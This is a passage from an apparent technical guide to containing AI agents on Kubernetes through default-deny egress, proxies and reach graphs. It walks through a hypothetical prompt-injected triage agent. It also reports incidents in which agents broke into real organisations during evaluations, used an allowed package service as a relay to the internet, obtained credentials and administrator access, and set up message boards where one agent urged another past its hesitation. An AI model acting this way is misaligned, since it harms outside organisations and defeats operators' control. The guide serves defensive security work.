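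Some agents need to share a folder with the host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and shares a folder that the user selects. Anthropic offers read-only access, full access and a mode that allows changes but not deletions. The software has to follow links before it checks a file's location, because a link in the shared folder can point to a file outside it. A compromised agent can still damage whatever the user has shared. It can also leave files there that do harm later if a trusted program outside the sandbox runs them.

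### Agent Substrate

Agent Sandbox gives each running agent its own pod. In May 2026, Google introduced a second open-source project, Agent Substrate, for very large numbers of agents. Bradstock (2026) announced version 1.0 on 5 November in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* and said Google was donating both Substrate and gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

Agent Substrate keeps a small group of worker pods running and shares them among agents. When an agent is waiting for a model or a person, Substrate saves the agent's state and gives the pod to another agent. In a demonstration on its website, about 250 agents share 8 pods, and an agent resumes in under half a second.

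The defaults are also safer than those of a plain Agent Sandbox installation. Every agent runs in either gVisor or a microVM. It starts with no credentials or network access, and the operator has to permit each outside connection. *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Google engineer Benjamin Elder, who recommends keeping credentials outside the sandbox and deciding there whether to allow each request.

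Sharing pods, however, makes operators depend on Substrate to isolate agents from one another. A Kubernetes network policy applies to a pod, so it can't set different rules for the agents that use the pod in turn. Operators have to rely on Substrate to control each agent's network access and to clear each worker before the next agent arrives. According to the website, Substrate does clear the workers, but all of these claims come from the project itself, and version 1.0 is only a month old. Substrate also requires Kubernetes 1.37, which many clusters may not run yet.

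### Keeping the model loop out of the sandbox

The agent runtime, which runs the model loop, usually holds the conversation, the key for the model service and credentials for other systems. Code that the agent writes can often read all of these if it runs in the same container, and a stronger kernel boundary around the container does not prevent this. Running the code in a second container in the same pod is a partial improvement, but the two containers still share a network address and, under Kata, a guest kernel. Putting the runtime and the code in separate pods is safer.

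METR separates the agent's code from the host in Hawk, its system for testing AI models. A trusted program runs the agent loop and makes all calls to the model. The agent's commands run in a separate sandbox that has no model key and, unless the operator allows it, no outbound access. The Kubernetes project describes a similar arrangement for Anthropic's agents, in which a small dispatcher collects tasks and claims a new sandbox for each session. The simpler alternative is to use long-running workers. Each worker holds a key, and successive sessions on the same worker share a working folder, so a compromised session could leave files for the next.

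Anthropic originally ran Claude Cowork's agent loop and the agent's code inside one virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left the code inside. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network.

One advantage of the original design was that no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command. A planted instruction or a careless approval by the user can lead that process to run a command unconfined. Operators who move the loop outside should therefore not give it a tool that runs commands on the machine where the loop runs. The same caution applies to tool servers, the programs that provide an agent's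 tools, because the sandbox doesn't restrict those that run outside it.

### The triage agent in a sandbox

Suppose the software company moves the triage agent's loop into one pod and runs the code that reproduces bugs in another. The second pod uses Kata and has no host mounts, service account token or other credentials. The company creates a new second pod for each bug report and changes nothing else.

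At 10:00 the agent opens the outsider's bug report. This time the report also includes a test program that exploits a kernel flaw. In the old setup, the program could have taken over the node and read the secrets of other pods on it. Now it takes over only the guest kernel of its own virtual machine, which contains a copy of the source code and little else. The company can remove the program by deleting the pod. Until then, it can send the source code to any internet address and try to contact other pods, because the namespace still has no network policy.

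A defender may see very little of what happens inside a Kata pod. From the node, the pod looks like one virtual machine process using some processor time, and security software on the node can't inspect the programs inside. Corporate customers raised this problem with Anthropic about Claude Cowork, and Anthropic now lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, though this doesn't provide live monitoring. The triage company would need to collect logs from inside the sandbox and send them elsewhere as they are written, because a program that controls the guest kernel can alter any logs left there.

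The planted instruction still works, because the loop's pod still holds the database password, the mail account and the repository token, which the company gave the agent on purpose. By 10:40 the agent could have sent out the same data as in the original setup, without trying to escape its sandbox.

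## Blocking outbound traffic by default

In its own virtual machine, the triage agent's code can no longer take over the host, but it can still send any data it has to any address on the internet. Default-deny egress limits this by blocking all outbound traffic from the agent's pods except to destinations the task requires. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends this, along with blocking access to unneeded parts of the internal network and logging all traffic.

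Few agents come with such a filter. Pirch and colleagues found that some have a basic one, such as IronClaw's list of permitted web addresses for tools, and that only one agent, NemoClaw, has fuller network filtering. A red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses) at the chip company NVIDIA spent six months testing agents. Among the failures it typically found in the agents it could exploit were missing controls on outbound traffic, according to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*.

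### One request, from the pod to the internet

Suppose a script in the agent's pod tries to download a file from files.example.com. To get the server's IP address, it first queries the cluster's name service, which runs in separate pods. That query is also outbound traffic, so the pod's network policy can block it. If the policy allows the query, the name service can still block lookups of names that the operator has not approved.

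Once the script has an address, it tries to open a connection. The network plug-in compares the address and port with the pod's policies and drops the connection unless one of them permits it. Many operators permit connections only to a proxy. The script then has to request files.example.com through the proxy, which checks that name against its allowlist.

If the proxy allows a request, its own connection passes through the cluster's firewall, which can block outbound traffic from every machine except the proxy's. The last control is in the cloud network, where an operator can place the agents' nodes in a subnet, a section of that network, with no route to the internet.

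The outer checkpoints matter because the plug-in usually enforces a pod's policy on the pod's own node, and an agent that gains root access to that node could remove the rules. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked an agent that had root access on its virtual machine.

These checks work only on traffic that passes through them. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) takes this principle from earlier research on company networks and concludes that the filter belongs outside the agent, where the agent can't ignore it.

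### A default-deny policy

The following policy, adapted from the Kubernetes documentation, blocks outbound connections from every pod in a namespace called `agents`:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

The first two lines give the format version and the type of object. Under `metadata`, `name` is for the administrators' convenience, and `namespace` limits the policy to the pods in `agents`. Under `spec`, the empty braces after `podSelector` select every pod in the namespace, and `Egress` under `policyTypes` applies the policy to their outbound connections. The policy lists no permitted destinations, so it allows no outbound connections.

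A second policy then opens the way to the proxy for the triage agent's pods:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-proxy
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: triage
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress
      podSelector:
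        matchLabels:
          app: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
```

This policy selects only pods labelled `app: triage`. They may connect to port 3128 on pods labelled `app: egress-proxy` in the `egress` namespace. Both conditions apply because the two selectors belong to one list item. An extra dash before the second `podSelector` would split them into two items, and the policy would then allow connections to every pod in `egress` and to any pod labelled `app: egress-proxy` in the agents' own namespace.

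Both policies still depend on a network plug-in to enforce them, such as Tigera's Calico, which the company describes in *Get started with Kubernetes network policy*. Policies also only add permissions, so if a colleague later creates one that permits all egress from the namespace, the default-deny policy stays in the list but no longer has any effect.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, a pod created soon after a new policy may start before the plug-in has applied that policy, and the API doesn't show when the plug-in has finished. Some plug-ins also leave existing connections open when a policy changes. Operators should therefore create the policy well before starting the first agent and restart running agents after tightening it.

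### Filtering by name

Standard policies match addresses, ports and pod labels, but operators usually identify services by names such as api.github.com. A popular service may have many addresses and change them without notice. The healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives each type of agent its own list of allowed destinations. Research and development agents, for instance, may contact only Anthropic's model service, GitHub and the project tracker Linear. The paper notes that someone has to keep the addresses behind those names up to date unless the cluster has software that tracks DNS lookups.

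Operators can avoid this work by permitting a port to any destination, but that gives up most of the protection. In April 2026, Red Hat published an example policy for OpenClaw agents, `openclaw-default-deny-egress`. The accompanying text describes an agent that can reach only the services it needs, but the policy permits ports 53 and 443 to any address. Port 443 carries almost all encrypted web traffic, so an agent under this policy could send data to nearly any web server.

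Some network plug-ins add rules to Kubernetes that allow traffic by domain name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) uses one of them, Cilium, to limit an agent to the cluster's name service, a gateway for tool calls and one model service. Cilium reads the answers to the pod's name lookups and permits the addresses that belong to approved names. The operator doesn't have to maintain a list of addresses, but many websites can share one address at a large hosting company, so approving one site can also permit others. A proxy can check the name in each request instead. In the paper's design, code sandboxes usually have no external access. When a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and someone has to approve it.

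Operators usually point programs to a proxy with an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. A program can ignore this variable, so the proxy is an effective control only if the operator blocks every other route out. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a safer command shell, does this by giving the agent's commands no external network, only a socket that leads to the proxy.

### A worked configuration

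*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a filter for coding agents on one developer's computer. The agent runs in a virtual machine, or in a container when it needs the graphics processor. In both cases, its traffic leaves through tinyproxy, a small proxy program at 10.201.0.1, port 3128.

Tinyproxy restricts outbound traffic mainly through two settings. `ConnectPort 443` limits the agent to encrypted web connections, and `FilterDefaultDeny Yes` refuses every server name that doesn't match an entry in a text file. The file lists package sources, GitHub, Hugging Face and a few model services. Its entries are search patterns, so an operator who copies the design should write each one to match a whole server name.

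The host's firewall, nftables, makes the proxy unavoidable with three sets of rules:

| Rule set | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Always | Drops the agent account's traffic to private networks, the range that contains the cloud metadata address, and addresses used by the private network tool Tailscale |
| Container | During a container session | Rejects everything from the agent's account except traffic to the proxy |
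| Virtual machine | During a virtual machine session | Admits proxy connections, address assignment and ICMP, the protocol behind "ping" |

Winninger turned off the firewall inside the virtual machine and left all filtering to the host, so an agent that controls the virtual machine still can't change the rules.

The isolation rules drop traffic to private address ranges, including the one that contains the proxy's address. Winninger added an exception for the proxy to the host's main rule table, but in nftables a drop in one table stands even if another table accepts the traffic. An operator should therefore put the exception in the isolation rules themselves and check that the agent can reach the proxy and no other private address.

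The system is about 1,500 lines long, and Winninger calls it an unverified prototype. Winninger thinks that OpenShell, a sandbox for agents that NVIDIA released in March 2026, may be much better. The layout can still be used on Kubernetes, where the two policies above replace the container rules, the proxy moves to its own pod, and the cluster's firewall blocks the private address ranges. The proxy's pod also needs its own policy that allows traffic to the internet but not to private addresses or the metadata address. Otherwise the proxy could connect an agent to internal systems that the agent's own policy blocks.

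### What a proxy can see in encrypted traffic

A program opens an encrypted connection through a proxy like Winninger's by sending the proxy the server's name and port. The proxy connects to the server and passes encrypted data in both directions. It can record the name, the time and the amount of data, but it can't read the request. With a decrypting proxy, the program's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the server.

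| Detail of the request | Standard network policy | Proxy without decryption | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Page or file on the server | No | No | Yes |
| Method, such as fetching or posting | No | No | Yes |
| Content | No | No | Yes |

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper about training an AI model in sandboxes, describes a proxy that decrypts requests and checks the server, path and method against an ordered list of rules. The proxy then applies ready-made rules for common package sources and refuses any request that matches no rule. In machine learning tasks, the sandboxes could download models but not datasets from Hugging Face's hub. For some Go programming tasks, the operators put specific refusals before the general rule allowing Go packages, because the package source also contained later versions of the code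 that the agent was supposed to fix.

Decryption has drawbacks. The proxy presents its own certificate to each program in place of the server's, so the operator has to install a certificate authority in every sandbox to make programs trust that certificate. Some programs stop working because they accept only a particular certificate. The proxy also handles every password and message in readable form, which makes it an attractive target, and it has to check the real server's certificate on the program's behalf. Winninger chose not to decrypt, partly to prevent the proxy from reading the content. OpenShell does decrypt, using a temporary certificate authority. An operator can also decrypt only some traffic, such as traffic to a code host where reading is harmless but writing is not. A proxy that decrypts can add credentials to requests, as a later section describes.

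Network filters can have flaws. In October 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported one in Vercel Sandbox that could let agents send data outside their approved networks.

### Paths that operators forget

A default-deny policy also blocks DNS lookups, which causes many tools to fail. Operators often respond by allowing DNS traffic on port 53 to every address. Red Hat's *Guide to Kubernetes egress network policies* says that such a rule guards against accidental connections but not against an attacker trying to take data out. Operators can fix this by allowing port 53 traffic only to the cluster's DNS service and configuring that service to look up only approved names. If all external traffic goes through a proxy, the agent may not need DNS access, because the proxy can do the lookups.

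OpenAI's agents obtained machine credentials at Hugging Face from the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254. A default-deny policy blocks this address, but a later rule that allows traffic to every address on a given port opens it again. Operators should exclude the address from every broad rule, block it in the host's firewall and use the cloud provider's own restrictions. Amazon's metadata service, for example, has a hop limit that keeps its replies from reaching most pods. *Caging the Agents* deliberately allows its security audit agents to reach the metadata address. Anyone who copies this should assume that a compromised audit agent can get the machine's credentials.

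IPv6, the newer internet address format, often needs separate firewall rules from IPv4. A Kubernetes policy that permits nothing should block both, but a host or cloud firewall may have detailed rules for IPv4 and none for IPv6. Winninger's isolation rules name only one IPv6 range, so IPv6 protection depends on the other rule sets. The operator should write matching rules for both formats or turn IPv6 off on the agents' nodes.

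Companies also connect their clusters to offices, data centres and other cloud accounts through private links. This traffic bypasses the internet gateway, so a firewall there doesn't affect it. The operator can remove the routes to these links from the agents' subnet, block the private address ranges and then permit each required service individually.

Kubernetes allows a connection between two pods only if the sender's egress policy and the receiver's ingress policy both allow it. If each team also denies incoming connections by default, one mistake in the agent's egress policy will not expose the team's pods.

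Standard policies never block traffic between a pod and its own node. Services on the node should therefore require authentication, and agents should run on nodes that don't host sensitive services. Most plug-ins also ignore pod policies for pods that share the host's network, so the operator should forbid host networking, as the admission policy in the previous section does. Kubernetes guarantees blocking only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, so the host's firewall has to block ICMP and other protocols.

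### Evaluations that were online by mistake

In 2026, Anthropic ran hacking tests in environments supplied by a partner company, Irregular. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got online and broke into the systems of three organisations.

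In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third test, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. None of these models had to break out of a sandbox, because they already had internet access.

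Anthropic found the three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Its first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was plenty of time for a live alert on outbound connections to be useful.

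Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, permit only a connection to the model service and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

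In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. These evaluations had live access by design, so checking for accidental connections would not have solved this problem.

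### Testing the block from inside

Anthropic and its partner could have found the open connection by trying to use it from inside the environment. In *Permission Denied*, a study of coding agents under security limits, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) probed each restriction this way before every run, and the run did not start if one was missing.

On Kubernetes, an init container can run such probes. It starts before the pod's main containers, and the same network policies apply to it. It should try to reach:

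- an outside server by its numeric address, over both IPv4 and IPv6
- an unapproved name, both through the name service and through the proxy
- the cloud metadata address
- a pod in another namespace

All of these attempts should fail. The numeric address matters because a failed name lookup can make an open connection look closed. One permitted request should also succeed, since a pod with a broken network would pass every other check.

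The pod must not start if the probes find a gap. GitLab runs its agents in a sandbox that limits them to a list of permitted domains. If the sandbox can't start, the job by default continues without any network limits, and only a warning in its log shows this. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. Even then, GitLab checks only that a command with the right name exists, and a project that supplies its own container image controls what that command does. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall or a Kubernetes network policy. An operator can apply either to every job, because neither depends on what the image contains.

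Strict lists also break legitimate work when an operator forgets a destination. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that logs the traffic it would refuse but lets it through, which helps operators write the list. This mode offers no protection, so it suits trial runs on trusted material. Operators can also change a running sandbox's rules, and the proxy confirms the change only when the new rules are in force. This avoids the timing gap in Kubernetes policies.

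### How agents respond to a refusal

Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under three levels of restriction. The first level allowed root access and an open network, the second removed root access, and the third also added an egress allowlist, mostly read-only files and tighter privileges. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them only when an action failed. Some tried again, some looked for another route and some gave up.

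Under the strictest level of restrictions, success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer, and few agents stopped early. The network limits may explain only a small part of the drop in success rates. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost root access, and then to 53.9% when all the other restrictions were added.

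How a proxy refuses a request also affects how long a tool waits. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error with the reason, so the tool doesn't wait for a connection that will never open. The task must also be possible within the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues found that the strictest level made 7 of the 89 tasks impossible. Anthropic asks its testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around the limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

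Blocking outbound traffic also makes an outside attacker's work harder. NVIDIA's testers normally try to open a direct connection from the agent's machine to their own. Where egress controls prevented this, the testers had to work through the chat with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still extracted several secrets, because the agent could read them and the testers persuaded it to repeat them in the chat.

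### The triage agent behind a proxy

Suppose the triage company now applies both policies and permits a few internal connections. The pod that runs the model loop can reach the customer database, the bug-reproduction pod and the proxy. The proxy lets the model-loop pod connect to the model service, the code host and the mail service. The bug-reproduction pod can use the proxy to reach only a package registry. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, and the agent's credentials haven't changed.

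At 10:00 the agent opens the outsider's bug report and follows the planted instruction. It queries the database and starts reading the repositories. At 10:05 it tries to send the first records to the outside address, but the proxy blocks the request because the address is not on its list of allowed destinations. The agent tries again with a different tool and gets the same error. It then tries to connect directly, but the network policy drops the traffic and the tool times out. Finally, the agent tries the upload from the bug-reproduction pod, and the proxy blocks it again.

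By 10:10 the proxy's log contains several refused requests for a server that the company has never used. With an alert on such refusals, the company would learn of the problem half an hour before the employee notices it at 10:40. The direct connection attempt may leave no record, because standard Kubernetes policies can't log blocked connections. The company needs logs from its network plug-in or cloud provider to see those.

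With outbound traffic blocked by default, the test program that took over its virtual machine in the previous section can't send the source code to an address the attacker chooses or contact other pods.

The agent can still do harm through the services it is allowed to use. It can read all 50,000 customer rows, and change them if the database password allows it. It can open the 199 repositories outside its task and write to any that the token covers. It also still has the mail account, so if the planted instruction had specified an email address instead of a web server, the agent could have emailed the records. The proxy would have detected only an encrypted connection to the company's usual mail service.

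## What an agent can reach through an allowed service

An allowlist names the services an agent may contact, but each of those services has connections and functions of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet but reached it through a package service that their network rules allowed. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over an allowed service, it can reach everything that service can reach. Often the agent doesn't need to take a service over, because many services fetch web pages, store files or run code for anyone with an account. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

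### Drawing a reach graph

An agent's reach is every system it could access, either directly or by taking over something it is allowed to contact. An operator can map this reach as a directed graph, drawing an arrow from one system to another when control of the first gives access to the second. The agent can reach any system that lies on a path of arrows starting from it.

Security researchers have long used such graphs. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) mapped one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, using arrows for logins, group memberships and administrator rights. An attacker who controlled almost any machine could take over many others. Administrators could change the setting behind each arrow. The tool picked out changes that cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation. Some arrows had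 to stay because people needed that access for their work.

The graph's accuracy depends on the rule for drawing arrows. *PECR* (2026), a method for deciding which network flaws to repair first, draws an arrow only if the policy permits the connection and a configured or observed path supports it. If the written policy differs from the deployed one, the method marks the arrow as unresolved. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) similarly warns that a graph of permissions shows only potential risk unless each arrow matches a workflow that could happen.

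This strictness works for connections, which an operator can test, but less well for takeovers, because nobody knew of the flaws in OpenAI's package service until the agents found them. Operators should therefore draw the arrows leading out of a service as if the agent already controlled it. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), by JFrog, which makes the package service, also advises assuming that agents will find and use any resource they can access. JFrog puts the computing time for the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, far more than a single deployed agent uses, but an outsider could still give such an agent a ready-made attack.

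### The triage agent's reach

Suppose the triage company takes the public package registry off the bug-reproduction pod's allowlist and adds its own package mirror, which fetches and stores packages as OpenAI's service did. The company's other agents use the same mirror. When someone pushes a change to the code host, the company's build servers run it, and they can also deploy software to production. The arrows are:

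```
model-loop pod        ->  bug-reproduction pod, code host, model provider
bug-reproduction pod  ->  package mirror
package mirror        ->  internet, other agents' sandboxes
code host             ->  build servers, outsider's account
build servers         ->  production cluster
model provider        ->  outsider's account
internet              ->  outsider's account
```

"Outsider's account" means any storage an outsider controls, including an account at the code host or the model provider. To keep the graph small, we assume that the build servers have no internet access and that the company has turned off the model provider's web-fetching functions. The graph also omits the database and the mail service, and it doesn't show what the other agents could reach from their own sandboxes.

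The model-loop pod can reach three systems directly and nine in total, counting those it reaches through other systems. The table shows which systems it can still reach when the company removes only one connection.

| Arrow removed | Systems in reach | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | None |
| Model-loop pod to bug-reproduction pod | 5 | The agent can't run code |
| Bug-reproduction pod to mirror | 6 | The agent can't install packages |
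| Model-loop pod to code host | 6 | The agent can't propose fixes |
| Code host to build servers | 7 | Someone has to approve each build of the agent's changes |
| Mirror to internet | 8 | New packages need another way in |
| Mirror to other agents' sandboxes | 8 | The triage agent needs its own mirror |
| Build servers to production | 8 | Someone has to approve each deployment |
| Model-loop pod to model provider | 8 | The agent stops working |
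| Code host to outsider's account | 9 | A proxy has to inspect traffic to the code host |
| Model provider to outsider's account | 9 | A proxy has to inspect traffic to the provider |

The three largest reductions would stop the agent from doing its job. Among the other changes, requiring approval for builds removes the most systems. But cutting the mirror's internet access should come first, because it removes every site that the company didn't put on the list. It lowers the count only from nine to eight because the whole internet is counted as one system.

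The agent can reach the outsider's account by separate paths through the mirror, the code host and the model provider, so the company has to close all three to block access. If it also gives the agent its own mirror and requires approval for builds, the agent can reach only four systems, all of which the job requires: the bug-reproduction pod, the mirror, the code host and the model provider. Allowing the mail service would add another path to the outsider, which the company could close only by checking recipients.

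### Relays to the internet

An allowed service acts as a relay when it makes a request that the agent couldn't make itself. OpenAI's package service did this in May and again in July. OpenAI says that on 12 July, for example, an agent used it to download a private 731 MB benchmark file. A service doesn't need to have a flaw to act as a relay. The agents also used a public screenshot service, which loaded web pages for them and returned them as images. An allowlist that included such a service would in effect allow much of the web.

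GitLab recommends limiting a package proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. This limit still works if the proxy is compromised, as long as a firewall outside the proxy enforces it. OpenAI's new rules forbid high-risk workloads any "direct or transitive" internet access, and they use separate firewalls that a compromised service should not be able to change. On Kubernetes, the operator can apply an egress policy to the package proxy's pod and send its traffic through a filtering proxy.

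GitLab also recommends blocking functions that aren't needed to download packages, such as administration, configuration and token renewal. Blocking token renewal would have stopped the method the agents used to become administrators in June, but not the takeover on 13 July, which went through the code that processes Ruby packages. A mirror can't refuse every request that reaches that code and still serve Ruby projects. GitLab therefore advises operators to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it were exposed to the internet, which in practice means requiring logins and installing security updates quickly.

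The same reasoning applies to services that exist for security. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the agent's pod has no route to the Kubernetes API server. Tool servers behind a gateway hold the necessary credentials and make changes for the agent. An agent that took over the gateway or a tool server would be able to reach the API server through it.

### Drop points for stolen data

An agent can also leave data on an allowed service for an outsider to collect. Anthropic learned of such a case in Claude Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for an outsider's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the connection was to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function.

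Anthropic closed this route with a proxy that reads requests to the company's service and accepts only the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine. The proxy also blocks settings that would make the service fetch outside addresses. Anthropic placed it inside the virtual machine because the company's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. On a cluster, the decrypting egress proxy outside the pod is a better place for this check, since it can identify which pod sent each request and an agent with root access in the pod can't alter it.

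Code hosts are harder to restrict because anyone can open an account and publish there. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing all of github.com can let data out. Yet the ready-made list of about 70 domains in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the guide for its Codex coding agent, includes github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. Operators can instead allow only part of a domain. For example, GitHub lets customers limit its coding agent to particular paths on a server, such as one project's folder. The proxy in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* inspects each exchange with the code host and can check, for instance, that the agent pushes only to its assigned branch. An agent could still write stolen data to that branch, and outsiders could read it if the repository is public. Agents that handle private data should therefore write only to private repositories.

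Codex can also restrict an agent to three web methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a read request can still carry data in its address. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents writing messages into web addresses that a shared page then stored. Method limits therefore work best on services that don't show one user's requests to others.

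### Message boards between agents

After OpenAI removed the shared credential and restricted requests to the package service, an agent started a second message board by creating folders through WebDAV, an HTTP extension for editing files on a server. A separate proxy that allowed only download requests would normally refuse requests to create folders.

Even read-only access leaves a weak channel between agents if the mirror fetches packages on demand. The first request for a package adds a copy to the mirror's cache, where other agents may be able to see it. Willison reports that the second board's folder names were in this kind of cache. Giving each workload its own mirror closes the channel but requires more storage and administration. Agents can safely share a store that somebody else fills in advance, because their requests don't change it.

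Agents can spread a problem through a message board to other agents that never saw its cause. During the July intrusion, one agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. At the triage company, an agent that had read a hostile bug report could pass the planted instruction to others through a message board.

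A shared mirror also supplies code to everything that installs from it. On 9 July an agent made OpenAI's package service store an image from an outside account under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* identifies its sandbox image by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so a substituted image would not match.

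### The dispute over package access

The package service may not have needed internet access at all. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Keirstead would have the agent ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the package in a read-only location. OpenHands, which sells agent sandboxes, also recommends an internal registry with only the needed packages and no outbound path in *Agent Sandboxing: What OpenAI got wrong with the HuggingFace hack* (2026), but acknowledges that keeping it up to date takes real work. It suggests Artifactory as one option, which OpenAI also used, but with live internet access.

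Makers of coding agents mostly give them broader network access, since an agent may need a package that nobody listed in advance. GitHub's agent can contact common package registries by default to download the packages a project depends on. Cursor gives its cloud agent general internet access unless the customer restricts it. OpenAI says choosing the right domains may take trial and error.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often agents need a new package. It examined 26,760 code changes that five coding agents proposed to popular public projects. Only 345 of the changes (1.3%) added a dependency, though the share was 0.1% for TypeScript projects and 6.1% for C#. At the overall rate, a company whose agents propose 1,000 changes would have to approve new packages for about 13 of them.

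The critics are therefore right about most routine changes, but the remaining ones are hard to plan for. Those 345 changes added 1,119 different packages, many of them in a few changes that set up new projects. The study may also understate the need, because it counted only packages that the agents recorded in a project's dependency files, not those they installed temporarily for a test. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add few packages because they often struggle to install them. A bug-reproduction pod may also need old package versions to match the software a customer was running.

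As a compromise, Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access to install what the project needs, then turns access off by default before the agent starts. Harmful code in a package could still use the connection during setup, so that phase should have no access to secrets. An agent that later needs another package has to ask for it, and a slow or unclear answer could lead it to look for a way around the limit, as OpenAI's agents did when they lacked files. A small program outside the sandbox could accept only a package name and version, check them and add the package to the store.

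A store filled in advance with the project's packages and their older versions should cover nearly all the bug reports the triage agent handles. A live mirror makes more sense for agents that start new projects, if the mirror's own outbound traffic is limited to the registries. OpenAI has moved towards the critics' position by now restricting high-risk workloads to cached internet content. Other research workloads can get live fetching case by case.

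### The triage agent's traffic

Suppose the company hasn't yet made any of these changes, and the bug report that arrives at 10:00 contains instructions for the agent to copy the repositories, look for a way out through the mirror and upload the customer records to the model provider with an outsider's key. All of these services are on the allowlist, so the proxy blocks nothing and an alert on blocked destinations doesn't fire. The attack differs from normal work in how the agent uses the allowed services. The case and its figures are invented.

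| Sign | Ordinary bug report | From 10:00 to 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods at the mirror | Downloads only | Attempts to upload files and create folders |
| Paths at the mirror | Package files | Administration and token-renewal pages |
| Failed requests at the mirror | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Data from the code host | 50 MB from one repository | 8 GB from 200 repositories |

GitLab describes normal traffic at a package proxy as monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and few errors, so simple alerts should work there. It suggests watching for long connections, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administration page. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* also lists repeated failures followed by a different approach. Some steps reveal a breach only as a sequence, because each looks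 ordinary on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of a package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request.

The triage company can see the methods, paths and errors in the mirror's logs. The company's egress proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it shows only the volume of traffic with the code host. The company would need the code host's logs to learn which repositories the agent opened.

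The upload to the model provider is the hardest to notice. At 200 bytes per row, the 50,000 customer records come to about 10 MB. An agent that sends the model a 100 KB conversation a hundred times while working sends just as much to the same address. An alert on volume would probably miss the theft, so the company needs a proxy that rejects the outsider's key.

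## Credentials limited to the task and kept away from the agent

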